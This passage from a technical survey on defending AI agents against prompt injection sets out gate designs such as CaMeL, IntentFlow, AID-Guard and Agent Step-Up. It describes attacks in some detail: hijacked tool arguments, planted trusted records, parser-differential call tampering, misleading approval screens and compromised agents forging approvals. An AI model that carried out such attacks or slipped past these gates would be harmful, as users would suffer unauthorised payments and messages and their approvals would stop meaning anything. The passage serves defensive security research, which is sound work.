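Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about denied and unlisted actions follows almost directly from these definitions. It assumes that every action passes through σ, which is defined only on A, so nothing runs unless σ allows it. They include adapters in the trusted computing base and say they should be hardened, but the theorem places no condition on them. An adapter that pasted a subject containing a line break into an email's headers could add a recipient that σ never checked, and the theorem would still hold. The next section explains how to build an adapter that avoids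 this.

Bhattarai and Vu set targets for such a gate, including blocking fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions, but report no measurements. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) built and tested a similar design. The untrusted part of the agent proposes only a kind of action and its inputs. A trusted gateway adds the authenticated caller, the session and other context, and writes the whole request in a fixed form for a policy engine to judge. A separate executor, the only component that can reach the outside service, refuses anything that differs from the approved request.

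SecureClaw also uses identifiers in place of contents. When an agent reads an invoice, the gateway keeps the document and returns a reference such as `INV_42` with a short summary. The agent can ask to send `INV_42` to someone, and the executor fetches the document only after approval. The attachment field in the table above works the same way.

On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks (0.64 per cent) succeeded against SecureClaw, compared with 31.48 per cent against an undefended agent. Ma and Schmid also tested the boundary directly, with a fully hostile agent that forged approvals, replayed old ones and mixed up sessions. The executor refused all 25 hostile requests and accepted all 4 legitimate ones. The main benchmark runs used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may differ for stronger agents. The executor's checks, however, do not depend on the model.

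All four successful attacks used actions the policy allowed. In three of them, the attacker chose the target, and in the fourth, the agent applied a permitted action to the wrong object. In SecureClaw's invoice example, the untrusted agent supplies the recipient's address. The gateway guarantees that the message goes to the address the policy engine approved, but the attacker may have chosen that address if the policy is too loose.

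### When a well-formed request carries a harmful value

The main objection to relying on request formats is that a closed schema limits what an attacker can express but may still allow the harmful choice. For example, a schema can require a valid email address, and `attacker@evil.example` is valid. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term *within-tool hijacking* for attacks that use an allowed tool but change a sensitive argument.

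Some fields are more dangerous than others. *SchemaCaps* calls an argument *authority-bearing* if its value can redirect the action, send data somewhere, change the person or tenant on whose behalf it happens, or change how it runs. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but must not influence the recipient. Enforcing this requires knowing where each value came from.

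CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of origins. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. One language model sees only the user's instruction and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. If a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting, the plan might look like this:

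```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Someone who posts malicious instructions in the channel cannot add a fourth line, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the channel, but they can still make `extract` return a false address. The interpreter therefore attaches two tags to every value, one for the sources it came from and one for the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their tags. For example, the policy for changing a password requires the new password to come from a trusted source. With a similar rule for recipients, the interpreter would refuse the third line above, even if the address really was Bob's, because anyone in the channel could have written the text the address came from.

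In tests by other groups, CaMeL provided strong security but made agents much less useful. When Xu and colleagues ran it on their 15 models, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 on a single model with 2.6 billion parameters. With no attack, agents completed 24.9 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 59.4 per cent without a defence, and an average run used 94,000 tokens with CaMeL instead of 28,000. Much of the loss in usefulness occurred because small models write poor plans. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15 per cent of runs never produced a working program.

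A better model reduces this problem but does not remove it. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, again without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the others, the plan did not do what the user wanted. In at least 17, the security policies blocked a harmless task, so the rules would block about a sixth of the tasks however well the model planned.

Fan and colleagues try to recover some of that work with a monitor called PACT. It gives each argument one of six roles, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role has its own rule about where the argument's value may come from. On the three strongest of their five models, PACT and CaMeL both stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and PACT completed between 38.1 and 46.4 per cent of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL, because Fan and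 colleagues describe CaMeL as judging each call as a whole, whereas the password policy that Nikolaou and colleagues print inspects a single argument.

PACT's results also depend on labels that are hard to assign correctly by automatic means. It made no mistakes on 17 test scenarios when every value was labelled correctly, but on 20 real tools its automatic classifier identified 87.1 per cent of roles and 77.4 per cent of origins correctly. A constructing gate avoids part of this difficulty because its designer assigns the roles in advance, but it must still establish the origin of any user value that passes through the proposer.

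Other work extends CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen, with a plan that contains all its branches before any model looks at a screenshot. Nikolaou and colleagues address rules about a whole sequence of calls, such as "a ticket that the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on", which a policy that examines one call at a time cannot easily express. Their system translates the plan into a finite model and checks every path through it before anything runs. It caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but they had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express.

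Origin tracking does little to stop honest-looking text from distorting a judgement. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting which actions an agent takes and how data flows between them, but give it no credit for protecting the agent's reasoning. For example, self-praise in a paper may raise the score that an AI reviewer gives it. This breaks no rule about origins, because the reviewer is supposed to base its score on the paper.

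### A trusted value that the user did not authorise

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a quarterly summary "to my manager", and the agent picks `legal-team@company.com` from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, so a check on where the address came from accepts it, but the user meant `manager@company.com`. Ameur and colleagues call such values *trusted but unauthorised*. They can come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document planted by an insider, and the agent may choose one even when nobody is attacking it.

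IntentFlow sits between the agent and its tools and requires each authority-bearing value to have an acceptable origin and to be authorised by the user's request. A language model first turns the request into an *intent contract*, a list of the action, recipients, paths and other values that the user authorised. A hand-written directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow then compares each value in the proposed call with the contract and with the text of the request. If neither contains the value, IntentFlow blocks the call or asks the user.

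In 50 cases where the wrong value came from trusted material, a check that considered only each value's origin allowed all 50 calls. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 harmless tasks in the set. A stricter check, loosely modelled on CaMeL, required each value to appear word for word in the request. It also blocked all 50 wrong values, but it rejected 16 harmless tasks in which the user had referred to a person or a server by another name.

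In a broader set of 200 attacks, 101 succeeded against origin checks alone and 24 succeeded against IntentFlow. IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments. The 24 that succeeded changed an email's subject, a calendar event's description or a file's contents, so an attacker can still get a phishing message sent to the right person.

These tests favoured IntentFlow. Ameur and colleagues generated most of the tasks from a template, gave the system a correct contract for each one, and told it which documents an attacker had written. When they had a model write the contracts for 400 of the tasks, no decision changed, but they think those tasks may have been too easy to reveal errors. The matching rule was also loose, counting any fragment of the request as something the user had written, so `ager@company.com` passed if the request contained `manager@company.com`. Xu and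 colleagues' proposed defence, CapLite, accepts only exact values.

IntentFlow depends on its directory being correct. If someone changes the entry for "my manager", the system will approve the wrong address. The payee table has the same weakness. An attacker who can replace the account number saved under "Landlord" does not need to alter the payment request, because the user did authorise a payment to the landlord and the gate will build it using the replacement number.

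The designer has to ask who can write to each trusted record. Adding a payee or changing an account number is itself an effect, so it needs its own request type, in which the user supplies the number, and preferably its own approval. An address book that collects contacts from incoming mail is not a trusted record, because any stranger can add an entry by sending a message. Untrusted text can also end up being treated as trusted when an agent saves it to a note and later reads the note back. In a controlled test of PACT, switching off the tracking of origins across steps reduced the share of attacks it stopped from 100 to 80 per cent.

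Xu and colleagues tested a related attack, in which the attacker plants a record that fits the user's own description of the item they want. It worked 49 times out of 104 against undefended agents, twice against CaMeL and never against CapLite, which accepts an identifier only if the user stated it or confirms it. That rule is inconvenient because users rarely remember identifiers. A gate with a list of saved payees could instead show the user both entries when two match "Landlord", rather than pick one.

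### What a closed format gives up

An agent can perform only the effects that have a request type. If nobody has defined a request type for cancelling a standing order, the agent cannot cancel it, even when that would be sensible. Bhattarai and Vu answer that designers can add a request type for any legitimate action and need to exclude only unlimited, free-form execution. This is true in principle, but someone has to foresee the need, write the schema and the adapter, and maintain both.

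The measured drop in task completion varies widely. SecureClaw completed 60.8 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack, compared with 70.1 per cent for the undefended agent. CapLite completed 28.1 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent undefended. It fixes the list of writes before the agent reads anything, so it cannot, for example, send one message for each overdue invoice it finds. But in 43 per cent of its failures the small model's plan had left out a necessary write, and stronger models would probably do better there. Between 8 and 12 per cent of the failures were requests for confirmation that went unanswered in the test but that a real user could have answered.

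Adding a more flexible field, such as `options`, `raw_headers` or `query`, to recover the lost tasks brings back every difficulty of an inspecting gate if the executor interprets the field's contents as instructions, because the gate then has to inspect them. IntentFlow's database tool has a query field that holds SQL, and without special checks 24 of 34 attacks through that field succeeded. Ameur and colleagues stopped all 34 by adding a parser that rejects dangerous statements, but this protection works only while the parser and the database interpret each query in the same way. A single such field can also defeat restrictions elsewhere in the schema. Carefully restricting an email's recipient doesn't help if `raw_headers` accepts a line that copies the message to someone else.

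Free text that only a person will read, such as the body of an email, is less dangerous because the executor treats it as data. It can still deceive the reader or carry a secret out of the company, so it is worth restricting where the task allows. A payment reference rarely needs more than a few words, and a reminder about an unpaid invoice can use a template where the agent fills in only the invoice number.

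When an agent keeps failing because no request type produces the effect it needs, adding another narrow type is usually safer than adding a general one. `get_balance(customer)` and `list_overdue_invoices(month)` may cover most of what people wanted from a general query field, and the gate's log of refused requests will show which types to add. Rare effects may not be worth a new type, and a person can carry those out by hand. Some tools, such as a command shell for a programming agent, are useful mainly because they accept almost anything, and they need different treatment.

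## Building the effect and carrying it out

A request to pay a saved payee holds a payee, an amount and a payment reference. A bank cannot act on that alone, because it also needs to know whose money to send, in which currency and to which account number. A constructing gate turns the request into a complete payment order and carries it out in seven steps:

1. Parse the request once.
2. Refuse unknown fields.
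3. Resolve every name to the object it denotes.
4. Fill in the trusted values.
5. Apply the policy to the resulting object.
6. Write the object in canonical form, the single permitted way to write a given value as bytes.
7. Execute that object and discard the original bytes.

### One payment order from request to execution

Suppose an agent sends this request to pay the October rent:

```json
{
  "type": "pay_saved_payee",
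  "payee": "payee-17",
  "amount_cents": 90000,
  "reference": "Rent October"
}
```

The table shows what each step does to it. The names and numbers are invented.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text above | A typed record in the gate's memory |
| Refuse unknown fields | The record as parsed | The same record, with only permitted fields |
| Resolve names | Payee: `payee-17` | Payee: H. Visser, account 62250918, version 4 of the saved entry |
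| Fill in trusted values | No customer, paying account, currency or payment number | Customer c-204, account 40017733, EUR, payment 8841 |
| Apply the policy | The complete order | The same order, now permitted |
| Write in canonical form | The order in memory | One line of bytes |
| Execute | That line of bytes | 900 euros in the landlord's account |

Parsing enforces each value's type and limits, so the gate refuses an amount of 200,001 cents at this point. Every later step uses the record, because code that went back to the text for the amount would be a second parser, which could read the amount differently. If a field itself holds JSON, the gate must parse that now too, instead of leaving it to the executor.

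The gate could drop an unknown field instead of refusing the request, since it writes the order itself. Dropping is convenient when harmless programs send extra data, but refusing is usually better for a payment. If an agent adds a field called `pay_on`, the payment is probably meant for a later date, and a gate that dropped the field would send the money today.

To resolve the payee, the gate looks for `payee-17` among the logged-in customer's own payees and copies the name and account number into the order. If it passed the identifier on for the bank to look up again, someone could change the entry between the two lookups, as with the symbolic links that defeated Janus. A person may take an hour to approve the order, and the version number lets the gate refuse and start again if the entry is at version 5 by then.

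The trusted values include every default. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) studied the software that carries AI agents' tool calls. They gave six commercial models a tool with an optional field, and five of the models left the field out in all 40 of their calls. If one component then fills in the default and another does not, the two work with different calls, even without an attack. The same difference affected 541 of the 4,693 published tool schemas the researchers checked.

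The policy check comes after these steps because it often needs values that the request lacks. A rule such as "at most 1,000 euros a day from this account" depends on the account, the currency and the day's earlier payments. If a person has to approve the payment, they too should approve the finished order.

The gate then writes the order as one line, broken here to fit the page:

```json
{"amount_cents":90000,"currency":"EUR","customer":"c-204",
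"from_account":"40017733","payee_account":"62250918",
"payee_name":"H. Visser","payee_version":4,"payment_number":"8841",
"reference":"Rent October","type":"pay_saved_payee"}
```

The executor receives this line, not the agent's text. The gate can keep a copy of the original request for investigators, as long as no later step reads it. Its main log should record the line that ran. In the attacks that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built against gates that inspect what they are handed, the log contained only the call the gate had approved, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong.

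### Canonical JSON

The line above follows the rules in Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785. It is an informational document, not an internet standard. Its purpose is to let two programs compute the same digest or signature from the same data, which requires them to agree on every byte. The main rules are:

- An object may not contain the same name twice.
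- There are no spaces or line breaks between elements.
- Each character has one spelling. Only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters get an escape sequence.
- Numbers appear as JavaScript writes them, so `4.50` becomes `4.5`.
- Names appear in order of their character codes, at every level. Lists keep their original order.
- The result is encoded in UTF-8.

A program must stop with an error if it meets invalid Unicode or a value that is not a number.

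These rules can still change a value. The number 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333, because JavaScript's number format cannot hold all its digits. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long or very precise numbers as strings. The payment order therefore counts money in whole cents and writes account numbers as strings, which also keeps any leading zeros.

Canonical form does not make untrusted data safe. If an object has a forbidden field, so does its canonical form. Two field names that differ only in capitalisation remain distinct, although some parsers treat them as the same field. The rules also leave look-alike characters unchanged, so two payee names can look identical on screen but have different bytes. A gate has to deal with these problems in the earlier steps, by keeping only the fields in its schema and taking names from trusted records.

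### Who holds the credentials

None of this helps if the agent can pay without going through the gate. An agent with the bank's access key in its settings can send its own payment order, and the bank will accept it. Anderson's rule that the system must always invoke the monitor therefore requires keeping the key from the agent. The gate can hold the key itself, as a hardware wallet does, or leave it with an executor that takes orders only from the gate, as SecureClaw does.

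In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) explicitly require a list of every credential, network address, process and connection that could produce the protected effect. Each of them must lead through the component that enforces the gate's decision, and the list needs a new version whenever one of them changes. To test these requirements, they also sent a change through a route outside the protected path, using a credential that the agent could not reach. The change went through, as it would for any agent that obtained such a credential.

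The prototype checked all 39 items on its list and found no failures, but it could not detect anything missing from the list. In a real company, a missing item could be an old access key in a configuration file or a second program with permission to send mail. Finding these is ordinary administrative work, and a gate's guarantee depends on it as much as on the code.

### How operating systems reached this design

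Garfinkel's study of Janus ended with a proposal to have a trusted process open files on behalf of the confined program. A year later, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, built it. They call the Janus approach *filtering*, because the program makes its own system call and the monitor only allows or denies it. In Ostia's *delegating* design, the program loses the ability to make sensitive calls at all. Opening a file works like this:

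1. The program tries to open a file. A small module in the kernel blocks the call and redirects it to a library that Ostia has loaded into the program's memory.
2. The library turns the call into a request and sends it to an *agent*, a trusted process outside the program (not an AI agent).
3. The agent checks the request against the policy.
4. If the policy allows it, the agent opens the file itself.
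5. The agent hands back a *descriptor*, a reference to the open file, and the program uses it to read and write directly.

A descriptor is close to what Hardy meant by a capability. It refers to one open file, so nobody can redirect it by changing a link after the agent has opened the file. The agent also performs operations that produce no descriptor, such as renaming a file, and returns only the result. Confined programs run with no privileges of their own, so they gain nothing by bypassing the library.

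The design removes most of the races described earlier because the kernel uses the agent's own arguments and current directory. File system races remain possible, but the agent can follow the known rules for opening files safely, whereas a filter depends on every confined program to follow them.

Garfinkel and colleagues compared Ostia with J2, the second version of Janus. The trusted code outside the kernel was about the same size, at 3,200 lines for Ostia and 3,000 for J2. Ostia's kernel module had only 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 in J2's, which matters because a mistake in the kernel can expose the whole machine. Ostia's policy code was also half as long, partly because the library translates some calls into others before sending them. For example, it replaces a call that shortens a file with calls that open, shorten and close it, so the agent needs no separate rule for the original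 call. This is safe even though the library sits inside the untrusted program, because the library can only send requests, which the agent checks. Similarly, an AI agent's side of a constructing gate can contain any amount of convenience code without enlarging the trusted computing base.

With delegation, the agent has to reproduce everything the program's own call would have depended on, including its current directory and user identity, or it will open the wrong file. Starting a new program cannot be delegated to another process, so Ostia needed a special kernel function for it. Opening a file took 31 millionths of a second under Ostia, 20 under J2 and 4 with no confinement. This slowed web serving, decompression and audio encoding by less than 1 per cent. Compiling a program, which opens many files, took about 25 per cent longer under Ostia and 8 per cent longer under J2.

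Linux now supports both designs. A *seccomp* filter is a small program in the kernel that allows or blocks system calls, but it cannot read a file path, because the path is in the calling program's memory. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes user notification, which lets the filter pause the call and notify a supervisor, a separate process that usually has more privileges. The supervisor can read the path, then either tell the kernel to continue with the program's own call or do the work itself and supply the result the program receives.

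A reply of "continue" has the same flaw as early filters like Janus, because an attacker can rewrite the path after the supervisor has read it. The manual therefore warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". A supervisor may let a call continue only if the kernel or some other protection would stop a dangerous version of it anyway. The manual's example is a manager for containers, which are isolated environments for programs. The manager attaches a disk itself when a program in a container tries to attach one, which the program has no right to do, but lets the call continue when the program tries to attach a temporary file system, which it could do without help.

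The other kind of reply allows Ostia's method. Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor can open a file and place the descriptor directly in the program's table of open files, a step called descriptor injection. Since version 5.14, it can inject the descriptor and reply in a single step, so an interrupted call does not leave a stray open file in the program.

The supervisor still has to copy the path before checking it. It must then confirm that the program is still waiting, because a signal can interrupt the call and the program may then reuse the memory that held the path. The manual's warning does not exempt supervisors that inject descriptors. They avoid the rewriting attack, but a program allowed to install more filters can still bypass them.

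### Testing defences on the same inputs

The operating-system work shows why a gate should perform the action itself, but it did not compare that approach with better checking on the same attacks. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz made that comparison for AI agents' tool calls. They first measured how often eleven parsers from deployed software disagree. In 43 of the 55 possible pairs, the parsers took different values for the same field from at least one of 22 crafted inputs with repeated or disguised field names. Ordinary inputs caused no disagreement.

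Two of the parsers came from official software kits for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They agreed on all 22 of those inputs. Another set tested how parsers handle types and large numbers. Of the 22 inputs in that set that at least one of the two parsers accepted, the other rejected 21.

The comparison of defences used 7,412 crafted inputs. The gate and the executor both used Python's standard JSON parser, but the gate kept the first copy of a repeated name and the executor kept the last.

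| Defence | Inputs that ran the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Strict validation against the schema | 352 |
| Gate parses once, then forwards the original bytes | 361 |
| Executor runs the gate's own object | 0 |

About 95 per cent of the inputs did nothing harmful even without a defence, so the last row is best compared with the 361 that did harm rather than with all 7,412. Strict validation hardly helped because most of the successful inputs were valid under the schema. Forwarding the original bytes gave no protection because the executor read them again in its own way, however carefully the gate had read them.

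Another defence is to parse the bytes with two parsers and refuse any call on which they disagree. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tried this on a smaller set of nine attacks. Three attacks succeeded with one pair of parsers, and one succeeded with another pair. The pair has to include a parser that makes the same mistakes as the executor, and a gate's designer may not know what those mistakes are. None of the nine attacks succeeded when the executor ran the gate's object.

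Removing parts of the successful defence showed that parsing once was not enough. When the gate kept fields outside the schema, 48 of the 7,412 inputs succeeded against one executor, which treated an undeclared name as a declared one. When the gate left JSON text inside a string unparsed, up to 148 succeeded.

Dropping undeclared fields also helped when a tool's server was hostile and added a field to the tool's published schema. Models filled the field with the user's private data, and an ordinary gate let the data through. In 190 such calls, a gate that kept only the approved fields sent none of the data. The server rejected every call because its schema required the missing field, so the attack was at least visible.

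The defence blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls that the commercial models had written, and it filled in a default that 200 of the calls had left out. Rebuilding a call apparently does not break it, though the test covered only four tools. SecureClaw and CapLite had much worse results, but they lost tasks mainly because of what their policies and plans did not allow, which this test did not measure.

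The parsers were real, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz wrote the gates' policies themselves, so the results do not show how many gates in use are exposed. They did report three deployed products in which the check and the action treated capital letters differently. Most of the attacks require someone who can alter a call between the model and the gate. Where the raw output was visible, none of the ten models tested wrote a repeated or disguised name into the call itself, although they copied such names into JSON text inside an argument.

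The defence does not check types, cannot follow schemas that offer alternatives, and parses JSON inside a string only if the operator has marked that field. No schema in the paper's survey had such a mark. Outsiders cannot yet repeat every test, because the paper withholds the names of some components until their makers have fixed them.

The executor never receives the ambiguous bytes, so it cannot read them differently from the gate. This explains the score of zero without depending on the choice of inputs, which would normally be a reason for doubt because the same researchers designed both the inputs and the defence. Someone may still find an attack on the gate's parser or on how the executor reads canonical JSON, but both offer much less to attack than every possible disagreement between two parsers.

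### Sealing the object in transit

If the gate and the executor run in one process, the gate can simply pass the object across. If they are separate, the order has to travel as bytes, which the executor must parse and which someone on the way might alter. Canonical form and a closed schema make the second parse harmless by leaving nothing to interpret. To protect the bytes from alteration, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz add a *seal*, a short code that the gate computes from the bytes and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid seal for different bytes. For the payment order, this works as follows:

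1. The gate writes the order in canonical form and gives the call a unique identifier.
2. It computes the seal over the order and the identifier together, using a key that only it and the executor have.
3. The executor checks the seal before it parses anything, and refuses the order if the seal is wrong.
4. It runs the order only under that identifier, and seals the result with the same identifier.
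5. The gate passes a result to the agent only if its seal matches a call that the gate sent.

Without the seal, altered calls injected between the gate and the executor ran on five of the six executors tested. The identifier is necessary because a model can propose several calls at once. In tests with mixed-up identifiers, a deletion the gate had refused ran in 10 of 18 attempts, even though no parser misread anything. With the identifiers sealed, the deletion never ran.

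Rundgren and colleagues give a different sequence for signed JSON, in which the receiver parses the data, checks its contents and only then verifies the signature. The receiver has to parse first because the signature is one of the fields in the JSON. A gate that sends the seal separately from the order avoids exposing the executor's parser to unauthenticated bytes.

A seal does not protect against anyone who has the key, so an agent must not be able to read the key. An attacker can also record a sealed order and send it again unchanged, so the executor must keep a record of the orders it has carried out, at least for as long as it would still accept them. In the example, a bank that refuses a second order with payment number 8841 would not pay the rent twice.

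### AID-Guard and its operation contracts

AID-Guard, the design by Tong and colleagues, covers the same steps and continues after the request is sent. For each kind of effect, the system's maintainers write and register an *operation contract*. It specifies how to write the request as bytes, how to find the object that a name refers to, what must be true at the provider (the outside service that carries out the effect), and what the effect does. Each contract has a version number, and a request must match exactly one permitted effect.

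The agent may propose a call, but trusted services work out who is acting, where each value came from and how risky the call is. The user approves a list of effects in advance, and the gate turns each one into a request that nothing may change afterwards. For payments, the contract would contain most of what the table above shows, written once for all orders.

Just before sending a request, AID-Guard checks again that it is the approved one and that the provider's records have not changed in a way that matters. The gate sends the version number of the record it relied on, and the provider must refuse the request if that number has changed. This closes the gap between check and use for data the gate cannot lock, such as a calendar on someone else's server.

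The design also deals with lost replies. Suppose the gate sends the rent payment and the connection fails before the bank answers. If the gate sends a new order, the landlord may be paid twice, receiving 1,800 euros. If it reports a failure and the user approves another payment, the delayed first order may still arrive. AID-Guard therefore treats the original approval as used until the provider gives a definite answer. It issues a replacement only after the provider confirms that the first request had no effect and will be rejected if it arrives late. If the provider cannot confirm this, the payment stays unresolved until a person investigates. Tong and colleagues tested the design with the payment company Stripe, in its test mode, and the email service Resend. In 80 trials with cancelled requests, simultaneous confirmations and cancellations, and crashes, no effect happened twice.

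In another test, a fully compromised agent submitted 44 attacks directly. Without protection, all 44 caused harm. AID-Guard blocked all of them and carried out 44 matching legitimate requests. Ordinary prompt injection was a less demanding test, since only 8 of 288 attempts succeeded against unprotected agents.

Under the strictest setting, in which the user's list fixes every argument and allows each call once, one model completed 20 of 48 harmless AgentDojo tasks, down from 41, and another completed 25, down from 42. Tong and colleagues took the list from the benchmark's own solutions, so a list written by a user or a model might do worse. Most of the additional failures came from calls to a permitted tool with arguments that did not exactly match the list. In a later run, a looser setting that fixed only the types of the arguments and allowed three uses raised the totals from 12 to 22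 and from 17 to 26, and still no attack succeeded.

The prototype was also slow, though Tong and colleagues had not optimised it. A typical protected call took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without protection, mostly because the prototype repeated its checks and saved each decision to disk before continuing. An extra four seconds would matter little for a rent payment but would probably be too much for an agent that makes hundreds of small calls in a session.

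## Showing the effect and tying the approval to it

A person who approves the October rent sees text on a screen, not the payment order in the gate's memory. If the agent writes that text, an attacker who controls the agent can describe a payment to the landlord while requesting a payment to someone else. The approver agrees in good faith, and the gate carries out the wrong payment exactly as it built it.

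To avoid this, the gate keeps one complete record of the effect, the *effect descriptor*, and uses it both to generate the approval screen and to execute the effect. In the rent example, the descriptor is the finished payment order. Using one record for both matters just as much when a language model reviews requests automatically, since its decision can also be based only on what the gate gives it.

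Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, tested the idea on AI agents that operate a web browser. A button labelled "Save draft" on a hostile page may submit a bank transfer. If a confirmation dialog takes its text from the label, or from a model that has read the page, the user sees a request to approve saving a draft. Irshad and colleagues' browser instead reads the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, and shows them on a card in its own window, where the page cannot change them. Attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of trials with no confirmation, 72 per cent with a confirmation based on the page's label, and none with the card.

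The approver in these trials was a program that refused every request the browser marked as high-risk. The zero therefore measures how reliably the browser marked attacks, and a person might ignore the mark. A page could also change the form after approval, so the browser compares the recipient and amount again when sending. A constructing gate doesn't need this comparison, because it sends its own record.

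### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures call this requirement *what you see is what you sign*. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase in work on legally binding signatures for European projects. A signed document should mean what it appeared to mean when the signer read it, with no hidden content that appears later.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that "what you see is what you sign" is wrong if taken literally, because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security also depends on the machine that runs the signing software, which the signer may not control. A gate's trusted computing base therefore has to include the code that writes the approval screen and the device that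 displays it.

European payment law has a narrower version of the requirement, called *dynamic linking*, in Article 5 of a 2018 EU regulation. The payer must know the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and the payment provider may accept the code only for that amount and that payee. Someone who intercepts the code cannot use it to pay anyone else. The regulation's preamble justifies the rule by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments. According to Mennes, in a security vendor's post titled *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*, people often call the requirement that the payer know the amount and payee "what you see is what you sign".

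The law does not prescribe a technology. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code. For customers who approve several payments together, the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* quotes a provision under which one code covers the batch's total amount and the specified payees. On that wording alone, moving money from one listed payee to another would not invalidate the code.

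An amount and a payee describe a bank transfer fairly well, but an email also has a subject, a body and perhaps additional recipients. A gate for AI agents needs to tie the approval to every part of the effect.

### How Agent Step-Up works

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that does this. Banks use "step-up" to mean demanding extra proof of identity before a risky transaction. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. They acknowledge that earlier designs for such approvals, including one from Microsoft, use the same basic construction.

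The gateway runs on a different machine from the agent. An action that needs approval goes through seven steps:

1. The agent sends a tool call and may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway turns the call into an effect descriptor and computes its *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the descriptor changes.
3. The gateway's policy finds that the call needs approval. The gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an approval number.
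4. The user opens a page that the gateway serves directly to their phone. It shows a card written from the descriptor.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a challenge based on the digest. It uses a *passkey*, a private key that the phone holds and the agent cannot reach.
6. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent asks again, quoting the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor.

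The gateway marks the approval as used in an indivisible operation, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use it. If the agent sends the arguments again in the last step and their digest differs, the gateway refuses to run anything.

In symbols, with Δ for the descriptor, h for its digest and c for the challenge:

```text
h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))
c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))
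```

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing digests, and JCS is the canonical JSON described in the previous section. The tag marks the challenge as an ASU approval, the nonce is a value the gateway uses only once, and the last field identifies a standing permission if the user grants one. Encoding the fields as an object keeps them separate. If the gateway concatenated their values instead, "12" followed by "3" would give the same bytes as "1" followed by "23", and one signature could be valid for two different approvals.

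The descriptor records the tool, the kind of effect, every argument with its type, all recipients or other targets, the user, the session and an expiry time. It does not include the agent's explanation. The gateway puts each value in a standard form before it computes the digest. For example, it writes file paths in full and splits shell commands into a list of arguments. Each tool has a closed schema with at most one amount and one currency, and the gateway never adds amounts, so an agent cannot offset a large payment with a negative number.

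ASU is a constructing gate, but the agent supplies most of the values in the descriptor. It therefore depends more on the approver than the payment gate described earlier does, because that gate takes the account number from a saved entry.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols over an unlimited number of sessions. Tamarin proved that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that whatever ASU executes after an individual approval is what the user approved, on three assumptions:

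- The user decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register their first passkey.
- The page on the phone shows the card that belongs to the challenge.

Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed. The last is necessary because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it, so a dishonest page could show one card and have the phone sign for another. The receipt would still prove which digest the phone signed, but not what the user saw.

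### Rules for the approval card

An accurate descriptor can still give a misleading card, because the agent chose some of the values on it. An agent can hide the harmful part of a long value behind blank characters, or name an argument so that it resembles one of the gate's own labels. ASU writes its cards by these rules:

- Put text values in quotation marks and show each value's type, so that the text "true" looks different from the logical value true.
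- Replace invisible or unusual characters with visible codes and flag them. Shorten a long run of blanks to a count.
- Cut off very long values, warn the approver, and provide a button to show the rest.
- Keep argument names in a separate section with a fixed prefix, so that none can pass for one of the gate's own labels.
- List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and check whether any recipient is new.
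- Flag any command that passes program code directly to an interpreter.
- Label the agent's explanation as untrusted and keep it folded away until the approver opens it.

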